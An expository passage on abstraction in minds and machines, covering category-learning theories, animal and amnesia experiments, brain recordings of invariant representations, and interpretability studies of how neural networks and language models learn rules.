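The new leaf is 6 cm longer than the average for A and 4 cm longer than the average for B, so a prototype theory assigns it to B. For the exemplar theory, suppose that the similarity between two leaves halves with every centimetre of difference. The total similarities are

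$$A: \; 2^{-9} + 2^{-8} + 2^{-1} \approx 0.51 \qquad B: \; 2^{-5} + 2^{-4} + 2^{-3} \approx 0.22$$

If people choose in proportion to these totals, they will say A about 70 per cent of the time. One unusual leaf from tree A accounts for nearly all of that tree's total.

The exemplar theory's prediction depends on how quickly similarity falls. If it falls by only a tenth with each centimetre, the totals become 1.72 for A and 1.98 for B, so the theory predicts a slight preference for B. A person who remembers every leaf but compares them only roughly can therefore behave like someone who remembers only averages.

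In 1978 Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer designed a set of categories to separate the theories. People learned to sort figures that varied in four features, each with two possible values. Writing the values as 1 and 0, the categories were:

| Category | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111 |
| B | 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000 |

The typical member of A is 1111, and that of B is 0000. A prototype theory predicts that 1110 will be at least as easy to learn as 1010, however the features are weighted, because it has every typical feature of A that 1010 has, and one more. But 1010 differs in only one feature from two other members of A, and in at least two features from every member of B. The figure 1110 has one such close neighbour in A and two in B, so an exemplar theory predicts that people will make more mistakes with 1110, and they did.

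The result counts against simple prototype theories for these categories. In 2000 David Smith and John Paul Minda reviewed thirty sets of data from the same design and argued that it encourages people to memorise the figures. The design has only nine figures, and its two categories are hard to tell apart, unlike dogs and chairs. Prototype theories often do better with larger categories whose members resemble each other more, particularly early in learning. People may well use both prototypes and memorised examples, depending on what they have to learn and how much practice they get.

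An exemplar theory still involves abstraction, because comparing a new item with remembered examples relies on general features such as colour and shape. It doesn't require a further representation of the category as a whole.

### Learning a category without remembering its members

People with amnesia seemed to offer a way to test whether such a representation exists. In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire showed them 40 dot patterns, all distorted versions of one pattern that they were never shown. Five minutes later, the researchers told them that the patterns all belonged to one category and asked which of several new patterns also belonged to it. They did about as well as people without amnesia, but much worse than them on a separate test of recognising dot patterns they had already seen.

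Knowlton and Squire concluded that the brain uses different systems to learn categories and to remember individual items. Someone who can hardly remember the members of a category but still sorts new items correctly seems to have stored a summary of the category.

Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki answered in 1998 that one exemplar model could explain both results. They assumed that people with amnesia store the patterns as everybody else does, but less precisely, so that different patterns seem more alike to them. The rates of decline from the leaf example illustrate this. A new member of the category might differ from a stored pattern by one step, while an unrelated pattern might differ from that same stored pattern by eight.

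| Memory | Similarity to the old pattern itself | Similarity to a new member | Similarity to an unrelated pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise (halves with each step) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Blurred (falls by a tenth with each step) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.43 |

A person recognising the old pattern has to tell it from new members of the category. With a blurred memory, the old pattern has a similarity of 1 and a new member has 0.9, so mistakes are likely. Categorisation only requires telling new members from unrelated patterns, and 0.9 is still more than twice the 0.43 for an unrelated pattern. Blurring therefore damages recognition much more than categorisation, even when both use the same kind of memory. Nosofsky and Zaki also found that after a week's delay, people without amnesia had become worse at recognition, while their categorisation had changed little.

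A man known as E.P. was harder to explain by memory for individual examples. His amnesia was so severe that he could only guess which dot patterns he had seen, yet he sorted new ones normally. If he had been comparing them with remembered examples, he should have sorted them poorly too. In 1999, Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery suggested that he might have learned the category during the test. They told people without amnesia that dot patterns had been flashed too briefly to notice, when none had been shown. These people still sorted the test patterns well above chance, because many of the patterns resembled each other and the rest didn't. E.P. could have done the same by keeping the last few patterns in mind. The amnesia results are therefore compatible with a stored summary of the category but do not require one.

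### Bees that choose the matching colour

In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to fly into a Y-shaped maze. At the entrance, a bee saw a sample, such as a blue disc. It then had to choose between two arms, one marked blue and the other yellow, and found sugar in the arm that matched the sample. After training, the bees also tended to choose the matching arm when the markings were black-and-white stripes in different directions, which they had not seen in the maze before. Bees trained with smells went on to match colours. Other bees learned to pick the arm that differed from the sample, and they also did this with new markings.

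Giurfa and colleagues took this as evidence that bees can form concepts of sameness and difference. Kirsh had assumed ten years earlier that insects have no concepts. But Alex Cope and colleagues showed in 2018 that a simulated network, modelled on the part of the bee's brain involved in learning, could produce similar results by a simple mechanism. Its cells respond less strongly to a stimulus they have just responded to. The arm that matches the sample therefore produces less total activity than the other arm, whether the stimuli are colours, stripes or smells. To learn the task, the network only has to associate low activity with sugar, or high activity if the sugar is in the arm that differs.

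The model learned at about the same rate as real bees. This shows that performing as well as bees do in the maze doesn't require a more elaborate mechanism than the model's, though it doesn't prove that bees use the same one.

People often say the model works without a concept, which is true if "concept" means a recombinable one. The model cannot compare one instance of sameness with another, as an animal must do to match a pair of circles with a pair of squares rather than with a circle and a star. But it does abstract in the middle sense, because its low activity represents "the same as before" across different stimuli and determines which way the model turns. The model therefore shows how little machinery a brain needs to produce an invariant representation.

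### Pigeons and ducklings

Edward Wasserman and his colleagues have studied how much pigeons can learn by association, the gradual strengthening or weakening of links between what the bird sees, what it does and whether food follows. In a 2023 study, pigeons sorted images, such as stripes that varied in width and tilt, by pecking one of two buttons. In some versions of the task, no simple rule separated the categories. The birds still improved with practice, though less on the hardest version, and a computer model that learned only by association improved similarly.

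A model of associative learning, like a nearest-neighbour learner, needs a measure of similarity. The modellers supply this measure for the model, while the pigeon's eyes and brain provide it for the pigeon. Associative learning therefore ignores some of the differences between images, even though it can do without explicit rules.

Earlier work by the same group showed how an apparent concept can turn out to be something else. The researchers taught pigeons to peck one button when 16 small pictures on a screen were all identical and another when they were all different. The birds applied this to new pictures, as if they had understood "same" and "different". But when there were only a few pictures on the screen, the birds often responded to different pictures as if they were the same. They seemed to be judging how varied the display was. A standard measure of variety, entropy, gives a display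 of $n$ different pictures

$$H = \log_2 n$$

bits. That is four bits for 16 different pictures but only one bit for two, while identical pictures always have zero. For a bird that goes by variety, two different pictures are therefore much closer to "same" than to the varied displays it learned from.

Ducklings appear to notice whether things are the same or different without any training. A newly hatched duckling follows the first suitable moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother. In 2016 Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik showed each duckling a pair of moving objects that had either the same shape or different shapes. The ducklings then chose between two new pairs, one matching and one mismatched. About two-thirds preferred the pair with the relation they had first seen, and the results were similar when the objects matched or differed in colour instead of shape.

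Because the test objects were new, the ducklings can't have relied on a memory of particular shapes. They may still have been responding to variety, since a mismatched pair has one bit of entropy and a matching pair has none. If so, they are sensitive to a smaller difference than the pigeons had learned to use. Whether they respond to variety or to the relation itself, something in their brains must be alike for a pair of cubes and a pair of pyramids. But the experiment tested only whether ducklings follow pairs with a particular relation, so it can't show whether they could use that relation for anything else.

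### Bacteria that follow food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which has no brain, is the simplest proposed exception to the claim that intelligence needs abstraction. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles into a new random direction and swims on. It tumbles less often when it is swimming towards more of a nutrient, such as the amino acid serine, so its runs in that direction last longer and it gradually moves towards the food.

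To do this, the cell has to detect whether the concentration is rising. Receptors on its surface control CheY, a protein that makes the cell tumble when the protein is active. An increase in serine quickly reduces the amount of active CheY. A slower chemical change in the receptors then cancels this effect, so tumbling returns to its normal rate if the concentration stays constant. The slower change serves as a short memory, and the cell in effect compares the present concentration with it.

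The bacterium gives shared responses, because it swims on in the same way whether serine or another amino acid, aspartate, is increasing. Unlike a thermostat, it also has an internal state that counts as an invariant representation, because different chemicals change it in the same way and removing it changes behaviour. This state is the level of active CheY, which controls the motors. Serine and aspartate act mainly on different receptors, but both reduce active CheY. Mutants that lack CheY hardly tumble and cannot follow a gradient. A definition strict enough to exclude the bacterium might also exclude the edge detectors in a vision program.

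*E. coli* has no recombinable concepts, as far as anyone knows. It cannot apply the comparison "more than before" to anything its receptors don't detect. It is also a weak example of intelligence under Legg and Hutter's definition, because it achieves only a few kinds of goals. Bacteria are therefore intelligent without abstraction only if abstraction is meant in its strongest sense and following a gradient counts as intelligence.

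### What behaviour can settle

If bees, babies and people with amnesia can each succeed in several ways, experiments on behaviour may be unable to tell those ways apart. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, show how serious the problem is for rules and similarity. Any rule $R$ can be rewritten as a measure of difference:

$$D(x,y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } R(x) = R(y) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

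If a rule defines similarity, two things count as similar exactly when the rule treats them alike. Calculating similarity is itself a procedure, so one could also call it a rule.

That example is artificial, but Hahn and Chater also give a realistic one. Suppose people sort cartoon animals by the rule that a "builder" has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. Someone who compares each animal with a prototype that has all three features, and accepts any animal that shares at least two, will give the same answers, and so will a neural network with one layer of connections.

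One proposal is to separate the theories by whether a new item must exactly match what the learner has stored, and whether the stored item is less detailed than the new one.

| | Stored item is as detailed as the new one | Stored item is less detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Match must be exact | List of past cases | Rule |
| Match can be partial | Exemplars | Prototype, in some versions |

"If it barks and is furry, it is a dog" is a rule because it uses only two features and either applies or doesn't. In an exemplar theory, the learner compares a large, brown, furry, barking animal with remembered animals described in the same detail, and a rough match is enough.

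Whether a stored item is a rule or an exemplar depends on how much detail it has compared with the new item. Exemplars can be abstract, such as the logical forms of sentences, and a rule can be very specific if the things it applies to have even more detail. Evidence that a mind uses abstract representations therefore does not by itself show that it uses rules. The long dispute between rule and exemplar theories is largely about how people compare things, and most versions of both theories already assume that people can ignore some differences.

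Hahn and Chater argue that a single result will seldom decide the dispute, but that several kinds of evidence supporting the same conclusion may be persuasive. The comparison must also be between representations that the learner actually has. The scheme doesn't cover Brooks's robots, because they don't compare new situations with stored ones.

Behaviour alone can establish shared responses. It can also provide strong evidence against a recombinable concept if an animal keeps failing on new combinations and researchers have ruled out poor motivation and an unsuitable test. Success is harder to interpret. Testing with new items can rule out memorised answers, but the pigeons passed such a test and still failed when there were fewer pictures.

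Cope's model suggests how to look for an invariant representation inside a bee. If the model is right, preventing the cells from responding less to a repeated stimulus should stop bees from matching new markings, but they should still be able to learn that blue means sugar. Watching bees in a maze isn't enough to test this, because the test requires recording from their brain cells and changing the cells' activity.

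## Brain recordings and people with exceptional memory

Recordings from brain cells can reveal internal states that behavioural experiments don't. Researchers often analyse these recordings with a decoder, a program that learns to tell from the cells' activity what an animal is seeing or doing. If the decoder succeeds, the activity contains that information. But the same would be true of a brain that used an unrelated pattern for every situation, so the decoder's success doesn't show that anything in the activity stays the same from one situation to another.

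### Testing a decoder on new situations

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used a harder test, training a decoder on some situations and testing it on others.

Suppose a monkey is following one of two rules and expects either a reward or nothing, which makes four situations. A simple decoder multiplies each neuron's firing rate by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "rule 2" if the total is above a threshold. The table shows two ways neurons might respond, in spikes per second.

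| Situation | Square code (neurons A, B) | Separate code (neurons A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, reward | 20, 10 | 20, 0, 0, 0 |
| Rule 2, reward | 30, 20 | 0, 20, 0, 0 |
| Rule 1, no reward | 10, 20 | 0, 0, 20, 0 |
| Rule 2, no reward | 20, 30 | 0, 0, 0, 20 |

The four points of the first code form a square on a graph of A's rate against B's. Neither neuron identifies the rule by itself, since A fires at 20 both under rule 1 with a reward and under rule 2 without one. But the two rates always add up to 30 under rule 1 and 50 under rule 2. A decoder trained only on the rewarded situations would learn to add the rates and set its threshold at 40, and it would then classify the unrewarded situations correctly too.

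With the separate code, a decoder trained on the rewarded situations would learn to compare A with B. It would identify the rule perfectly in those situations but do no better than chance in the other two, where both neurons are silent. A decoder trained on all four situations would get them all right by learning two unrelated signs for each rule. Like Block's lookup table, this code does not link one case to another.

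The separate code, however, has the advantage that a simple decoder can divide its four situations in any way. In the square code, the same decoder cannot pick out "rule 1 with a reward or rule 2 without one", because these are opposite corners of the square and no straight line separates them from the other two.

A brain can have some of both advantages. Suppose the square code had a third neuron that fired at 8 in those two situations and was silent otherwise. A decoder could then use that neuron to pick out the opposite corners, and a rule decoder trained on the rewarded situations would still work on the unrewarded ones. If the third neuron fired at 20 instead, the rule decoder would give it too much weight and get both unrewarded situations wrong.

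Bernardi and colleagues also tried their test on a simulated network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. Eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. An ordinary decoder could read all 35 splits from the network's last hidden layer, but only the two that the network was trained to report transferred to new digits.

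### Monkeys and people who infer a hidden rule

In the main experiment, two monkeys saw one of four patterns on a screen and had to either release a button or keep holding it. For two of the patterns, a correct response earned a drink. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every pattern switched without warning. The monkeys usually got the first pattern after a switch wrong, but then did better than chance on the patterns they had not yet seen since the switch, so they seemed to have inferred that all the responses had changed together.

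The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in two areas of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Four patterns and two rules make eight situations, so there were again 35 ways to divide them. An ordinary decoder could read most of these from each area, but only a few transferred. Just before a new pattern appeared, the current rule and the previous trial's outcome (reward or no reward) transferred in all three areas. The monkey's previous action transferred only in the prefrontal areas, although an ordinary decoder could also read it from the hippocampus.

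After the pattern appeared, an ordinary decoder could still identify the rule about 90 per cent of the time in one prefrontal area, but a decoder tested on new situations no longer did better than chance. In the hippocampus, the rule could still be decoded in new situations. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cells may have been combining the rule with the pattern to choose a response. If so, a brain area can represent a rule in a general form at one moment and in a form tied to particular cases a second later.

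When the monkeys made mistakes, transfer of the rule fell by about 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding fell by an estimated 5 to 7 points, but these estimates were much less precise and the falls were not significant. The difference between the two measures suggests that the general form of the code is what helps the monkey, but the possibility that ordinary decoding also fell weakens this evidence.

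Bernardi and colleagues also acknowledge that only the decoder faced new situations, since the monkeys had seen all eight many times. They add that a monkey could have made the same inference from a large lookup table of possible sequences of trials, with no general representation of the rule. Transfer is evidence that part of the code stays the same across situations. But because the researchers did not alter the cells' activity, the link with mistakes is only indirect evidence that this part of the code drives behaviour, which an invariant representation must do.

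Other experiments tested transfer to different stimuli. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, one pair of colours showed monkeys which of two contexts applied, and later a different pair did the same. Early in learning, cells that distinguished the contexts with one pair of colours tended not to with the other. After learning, many of the same cells distinguished them with both, and a decoder trained on one pair worked on the other. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. A signal for "same" or "different" appeared in the prefrontal cortex before the monkeys prepared to act, and it generalised to new pairs of numbers.

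In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference behavior* (2023, published in *Nature* in 2024), Courellis, Minxha and colleagues gave a task much like that of Bernardi's monkeys to patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The researchers recorded from four regions, and only the hippocampus represented several features of the task, including the hidden rule, in a form that transferred. It did so only after patients had learned to infer the rule. Learning by trial and error and learning from spoken instructions had similar effects, so telling somebody about a rule can apparently reorganise the hippocampus's representation of the task within a session.

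This is better evidence than a recording made only after training, because the change in the code accompanied a change in what people could do. Still, patients who understood the task may also have paid more attention to it. The task was also simple, and in *The shape of our thoughts* the researchers say they would like to use richer, more natural tasks that let them follow learning in finer detail.

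### Cells that respond to one person

Some brain cells seem to respond to a particular person however that person appears. For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) showed pictures to eight patients with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The researchers recorded 993 units, each either one cell or a few that the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object.

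One cell fired for all seven pictures showing the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and for none of the 80 others, which included pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs and a drawing of Halle Berry, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. A third recording site responded to the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The site also responded to the words "Sydney Opera", so the fact that the buildings look somewhat alike cannot fully explain its responses.

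Only eight of the 132 units responded to both a person or thing and its written name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, a later study, considered only units that responded to exactly one picture, and found that 86 of 314 also responded to the name. Some cells also respond to spoken names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes one that fired for three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg.

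The clearest evidence that such cells respond to meaning comes from a study of reading. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports that cells that responded to a particular noun fired again when a later pronoun referred to it. A word like "she" can refer to many different people, so the cells could not have been responding to the word's appearance or sound.

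These findings do not mean that the brain has a single cell for each person we know. Some units responded to two people. Researchers could show only about 90 pictures in a session, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that finding one that excites a cell so quickly suggests the cell would respond to other things too.

Some cells in the region group faces by appearance. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, found cells that respond to faces with similar features, whoever the faces belong to, so these cells also treat different pictures alike. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, argue that a full memory combines the mostly invariant cells in this region with sensory detail held elsewhere in the brain.

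The function of the person cells is also unclear. The patients only had to say whether each picture contained a human face, and the Aniston cell could not help with that. People who have lost parts of this region on both sides of the brain generally still perceive pictures normally. Quian Quiroga and colleagues therefore suggest that the cells help form long-term memories. The cells are good evidence of a state that stays the same across very different inputs, but nobody has shown that changing one changes whom a patient recognises.

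### Cells that respond to combinations

Many cells in the prefrontal cortex respond to hard-to-describe mixtures of features. In one experiment, two monkeys saw two pictures, one after the other, and had to remember both pictures and their order. There were four possible first pictures, three possible second pictures and two kinds of memory test, which made 24 combinations. One cell responded mainly to a particular first picture, and more strongly before one kind of test than the other.

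Researchers estimated from 237 recorded cells that, with enough cells of this type, a simple decoder could divide the 24 situations into two groups in all $2^{24}$ (nearly 17 million) possible ways. If each cell had responded to only one feature, the decoder could have made fewer than $2^8$ (256) of these divisions. When the monkeys made mistakes in one of the two tests, the cells' activity separated the situations less well, even though a decoder could still identify both pictures. The separation therefore seemed to help the monkeys respond correctly.

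These results suggest a brain that works like the separate code, but they don't rule out a code that also captures what situations have in common. The experiment with 24 situations measured only how well the cells' activity distinguished them. As the example with three neurons shows, a code can keep every situation distinct and still let a decoder transfer, and Bernardi and colleagues found both properties in the same recordings.

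*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports hippocampal recordings from people who used a joystick to chase prey in a computer game. Individual cells responded to combinations of the player's position, the prey's position, a predator's position and the direction of the player's gaze. The researchers interpret the overall pattern of activity as keeping these variables distinct while still allowing generalisation.

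### Learning without simple rules

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that brains may learn as artificial neural networks do, by blindly fitting a huge number of cases, much as evolution adapts a species. In their view, such networks interpolate, giving a new case an answer between those for similar past cases, rather than discovering simple rules that a person could understand.

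For example, somebody who has thrown a ball at every whole angle from 10 to 80 degrees can estimate how far it will go at 42.5 degrees by taking a value between the distances for 42 and 43, without knowing anything about gravity. The same estimate would be wrong on the Moon, but the law of motion would still work there with a smaller value for gravity.

Hasson and colleagues thus deny that a brain needs simple rules to cope with a complicated world. Their position is compatible with abstraction in the middle sense. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, which adopts their view, says that with enough data, such a system's representations come to approximate the objects and scenes behind the images on the retina. A state that corresponds to an object seen from many angles is an invariant representation, however complicated the calculation that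 produces it. Interpolation, like the nearest-neighbour learner, also needs some measure of which past cases are similar to the new one.

Their argument is a greater challenge to the claim that brains need recombinable concepts. Dense experience can help a person recognize a familiar chair from a new angle, but it is less obvious how it helps them handle an idea unlike anything they have met. Hasson and colleagues apply their account mainly to fast abilities such as perception, and leave open how deliberate reasoning might develop from them.

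### Shereshevsky

A person who remembered nearly every detail and could not think in general terms might be the real-life equivalent of Borges's Funes. The psychologist Alexander Luria thought he had found such a person in Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian journalist who later performed feats of memory on stage, and studied him for about thirty years. *Hyper memory, synaesthesia, savants Luria and Borges revisited* reports that Shereshevsky could repeat long lists of words 12 or 16 years after learning them. He often did this by imagining the words placed along a street. He also had synaesthesia, so sounds gave him sensations of colour, touch and taste.

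By Luria's account, Shereshevsky struggled with metaphors and abstract ideas, and said he could understand only what he could visualise. He had trouble remembering faces because they seemed to keep changing. Luria also describes giving him a table of numbers whose rows began 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 5 and 3 4 5 6. Shereshevsky memorised it as he would any other table and did not notice the pattern. Most people would look for a pattern to save effort, but he could remember the numbers without one.

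In a 2017 *New Yorker* article, Reed Johnson reported that, according to a relative, Shereshevsky could be forgetful in daily life and practised for hours for his performances. His memory may therefore have depended more on technique than Luria's readers tend to assume. The link between his synaesthesia and his memory is also doubtful. *Components of Attention in Grapheme-Color Synesthesia* notes that many synaesthetes have ordinary memories and that some people with exceptional memories report no synaesthesia. *Do Synesthetes Have a General Advantage in Visual Search and Episodic Memory?* found that a group of synaesthetes had no memory advantage over similar non-synaesthetes.

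Even if Luria was right about everything, Shereshevsky did not lack abstraction. A man who pictures a horse on a street whenever he hears the word "horse" knows that the word applies to many animals. Shereshevsky also worked as a journalist and talked about his own mind, and he could not have done either without concepts that he could recombine. Luria's evidence is that Shereshevsky found some general ideas difficult and overlooked some patterns, as other people do to a lesser extent.

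### People who remember nearly every day

A few people can say what they did on almost any date in their adult lives. Psychologists call this highly superior autobiographical memory. The first person studied in detail, known as AJ, described her memory as "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting", according to *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, a review of the research.

The ability has limits. In 2012 Aurora LePort and colleagues tested eleven people who have it and found that they did about as well as others on most standard laboratory tests of memory. In *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory* (2016), LePort, Stark and colleagues found that people with the ability remembered no more events from a week earlier than other people did, but were better at recalling events from a month, a year or ten years earlier. This suggests that they forget their lives more slowly,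 rather than taking in more detail at the time.

People with exceptional memory also misremember. In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues tested 20 of them against 38 other people. In one test, people studied lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later had to say which words they had seen. Both groups often remembered seeing a related word that was not on the list, such as "sleep". The two groups were also about equally likely to say they had seen footage of a plane crash that nobody had filmed.

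The word test suggests that these people remember the general theme of a list as well as its words. But memories of individual items might be enough to explain the result, as with amnesia and category learning. "Sleep" is similar to every word on the list, so comparing it with all of them could make it seem familiar even if no theme is stored.

People with this ability generally hold conversations and manage ordinary lives, so they can evidently use general concepts. However, researchers have tested their memory much more thoroughly than their reasoning, and AJ had weaknesses in some of the abilities people use to organise and control their thinking. Researchers also don't know why most people with this ability are not flooded with memories. Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, propose that they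 may be unusually good at keeping unwanted memories out of mind, which would mean they ignore details without forgetting them.

If AJ remembers most of her days and can still apply old concepts to new things, her case alone refutes the claim that general thought requires forgetting most of one's life. A single person with both exceptional memory and trouble with abstract ideas would not show that one causes the other, because the two may have occurred together by chance. Shereshevsky's case is even weaker evidence, since most of what people know about his thinking comes from one observer. None of these people copes with varied new situations while consistently failing tests of general concepts, which is what a case would have to show to count against the need for abstraction.

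## Experiments on what neural networks learn inside

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial neural network, change any unit and run the same input again, which they can rarely do with a human brain. This lets them test whether an internal state is an invariant representation. They also control all of the network's training data, so they can find out when it forms invariant representations and when it works without them.

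### Memorising random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomly labelled every training picture in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. One frog might be labelled "truck" and another "ship", so the labels followed no pattern that could help with new pictures. A network with about 1.6 million weights still learned the assigned label of every training picture. On new pictures it was right 9.8 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also got every training picture right, along with about 86 per cent of the new ones.

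Networks could even learn labels for pictures made of random noise. In a larger collection of a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a network learned 95 per cent of the random labels. A perfect score on the training pictures therefore doesn't show whether a network has memorised them or found something they have in common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that deep networks can still generalise, but the result means their design alone cannot explain why, since the same design can also memorise.

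A network trained on random labels resembles Block's lookup table on the pictures it has seen, but it has no useful answer for any others. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then retrained them on different pictures. The earlier training sometimes made the new task easier, so the networks must have learned something general about pictures, not just memorised each one separately. Under other conditions it made the task harder, because the later layers had become too specialised.

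### Networks that memorise first and generalise later

A network can also change how it solves a task. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, which is written 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols themselves did not show that 8 comes after 7.

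Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of the answers in that half right within 1,000 training steps, but did little better than chance on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of those right. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking". The delay was usually shorter when the network was trained on more of the table. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in simpler statistical methods, including linear regression.

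The network did not generalise on some tables. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, it memorised the answers it was trained on but did not learn the rule in the time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

### Addition by turning around a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a neural network on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and worked out what it had learned. The network represented each number as an angle. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding 60 and 80 means turning 60 steps from 0 and then 80 more. This passes 0 again and ends at 27, the correct answer.

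The network did this with several circles at once. On each circle, moving up by one number means moving $k$ steps around, where $k$ differs between circles. The network combined the angles for $a$ and $b$ and scored every possible answer $c$ by adding up five waves:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52$$

Each wave has a weight, $\alpha_k$. At the right answer, every cosine equals 1. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the wave with $k = 14$, almost the same as the right answer, but −0.990 on the wave with $k = 35$. If all five waves had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and this wrong answer about 1.4.

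Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network's calculations. Its answers got clearly worse when they removed any of the five waves and slightly better when they removed everything else, so the rest was mostly leftover noise. The combined angle is an invariant representation because 3 + 5 and 60 + 61 both produce the angle for 8. Without the angle information, the network can no longer add.

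They could also follow the change from memorising to adding. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, it built up the circles, but its answers to new pairs hardly improved. It then dropped the memorised answers, and its score on new pairs rose quickly. Training included weight decay, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero and so favours solutions that need smaller weights. Without this or a similar pressure, the network never generalised. Someone who tested only its answers during the middle period would have concluded that it had no general method, although most of the method was already there.

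Circles are not the only possible solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks trained with different settings can learn different mechanisms for the same task. Chance also seems to influence which circles a network uses. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes this to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some of the random starting weights have an early advantage.

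### Roles in a language model

The networks in these experiments were small and learned a single task. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the inner workings of Llama3-70B, a large model trained on ordinary text. They gave it the ABA and ABB patterns from the infant experiments, using random English words. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished one, such as "lamp river lamp", "coat seven coat" and "stone green", where the correct next word is "stone". The model completed 95 per cent of the prompts correctly.

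Language models of this type are transformers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) explains that a transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each word, and each layer adds to those numbers. Components called attention heads carry information from one word's list to another's. Some heads continue literal repetitions. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier, they help predict "Sally" the next time "Aunt" appears. These heads aren't enough for the ABA task, because "stone green" has not appeared before.

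Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that together solve the task:

| Heads | Where in the model | What they do with "lamp river lamp … stone green" |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | Early layers | Match the last "lamp" with the one in first place and mark it with the role A |
| Symbolic induction heads | Middle layers | Work out from the finished examples that the next word should have role A |
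| Retrieval heads | Late layers | Find the word with role A in the unfinished example, which is "stone" |

Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different rules to show that the early and middle heads carry roles, not words. The ABB partner of the example above reads "river lamp lamp", "seven coat coat" and "green stone", so its answer is also "stone". They recorded a head's activity on the ABB prompt and copied it into the model as it processed the ABA prompt. The answer should have stayed the same if the activity stood for a word, but shifted towards "green", the second word in the ABA prompt's unfinished example, if it stood for role B. For the early and middle heads, this shift occurred.

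Yang and colleagues tested the late heads with two ABA prompts whose unfinished examples had the same words in opposite orders. Copying the heads' activity between these prompts moved the model towards the other word, so these heads carried the word itself. They also switched off heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of them before the probability fell to zero.

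The roles are therefore invariant representations. They also come closer to recombinable concepts than the signal in the model of the bee's brain, because the language model can give role A to any word and then use the role to pick out that word. But the experiment covered only two rules, both based on whether two words are the same. The roles were also not perfectly abstract, since the activity of the early and middle heads also depended somewhat on which words were in the prompt. Yang and colleagues think this dependence might help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

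### How training determines whether roles appear

Llama3-70B was trained on so much text that nobody could say which part of it had produced these heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained smaller networks from scratch, which let them vary the training data. Most were transformers with about 90 million weights. Each prompt gave one complete ABA or ABB example, followed by two new words, and the network had to supply the next word.

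When the training data were varied enough, the networks developed symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama. They applied the rule by gradually changing the representation of the final two words from layer to layer, whereas Llama uses two further groups of heads. In the early layers, a decoder trained on one rule could identify the words' roles under the other rule, and in the later layers it could identify which word was the answer.

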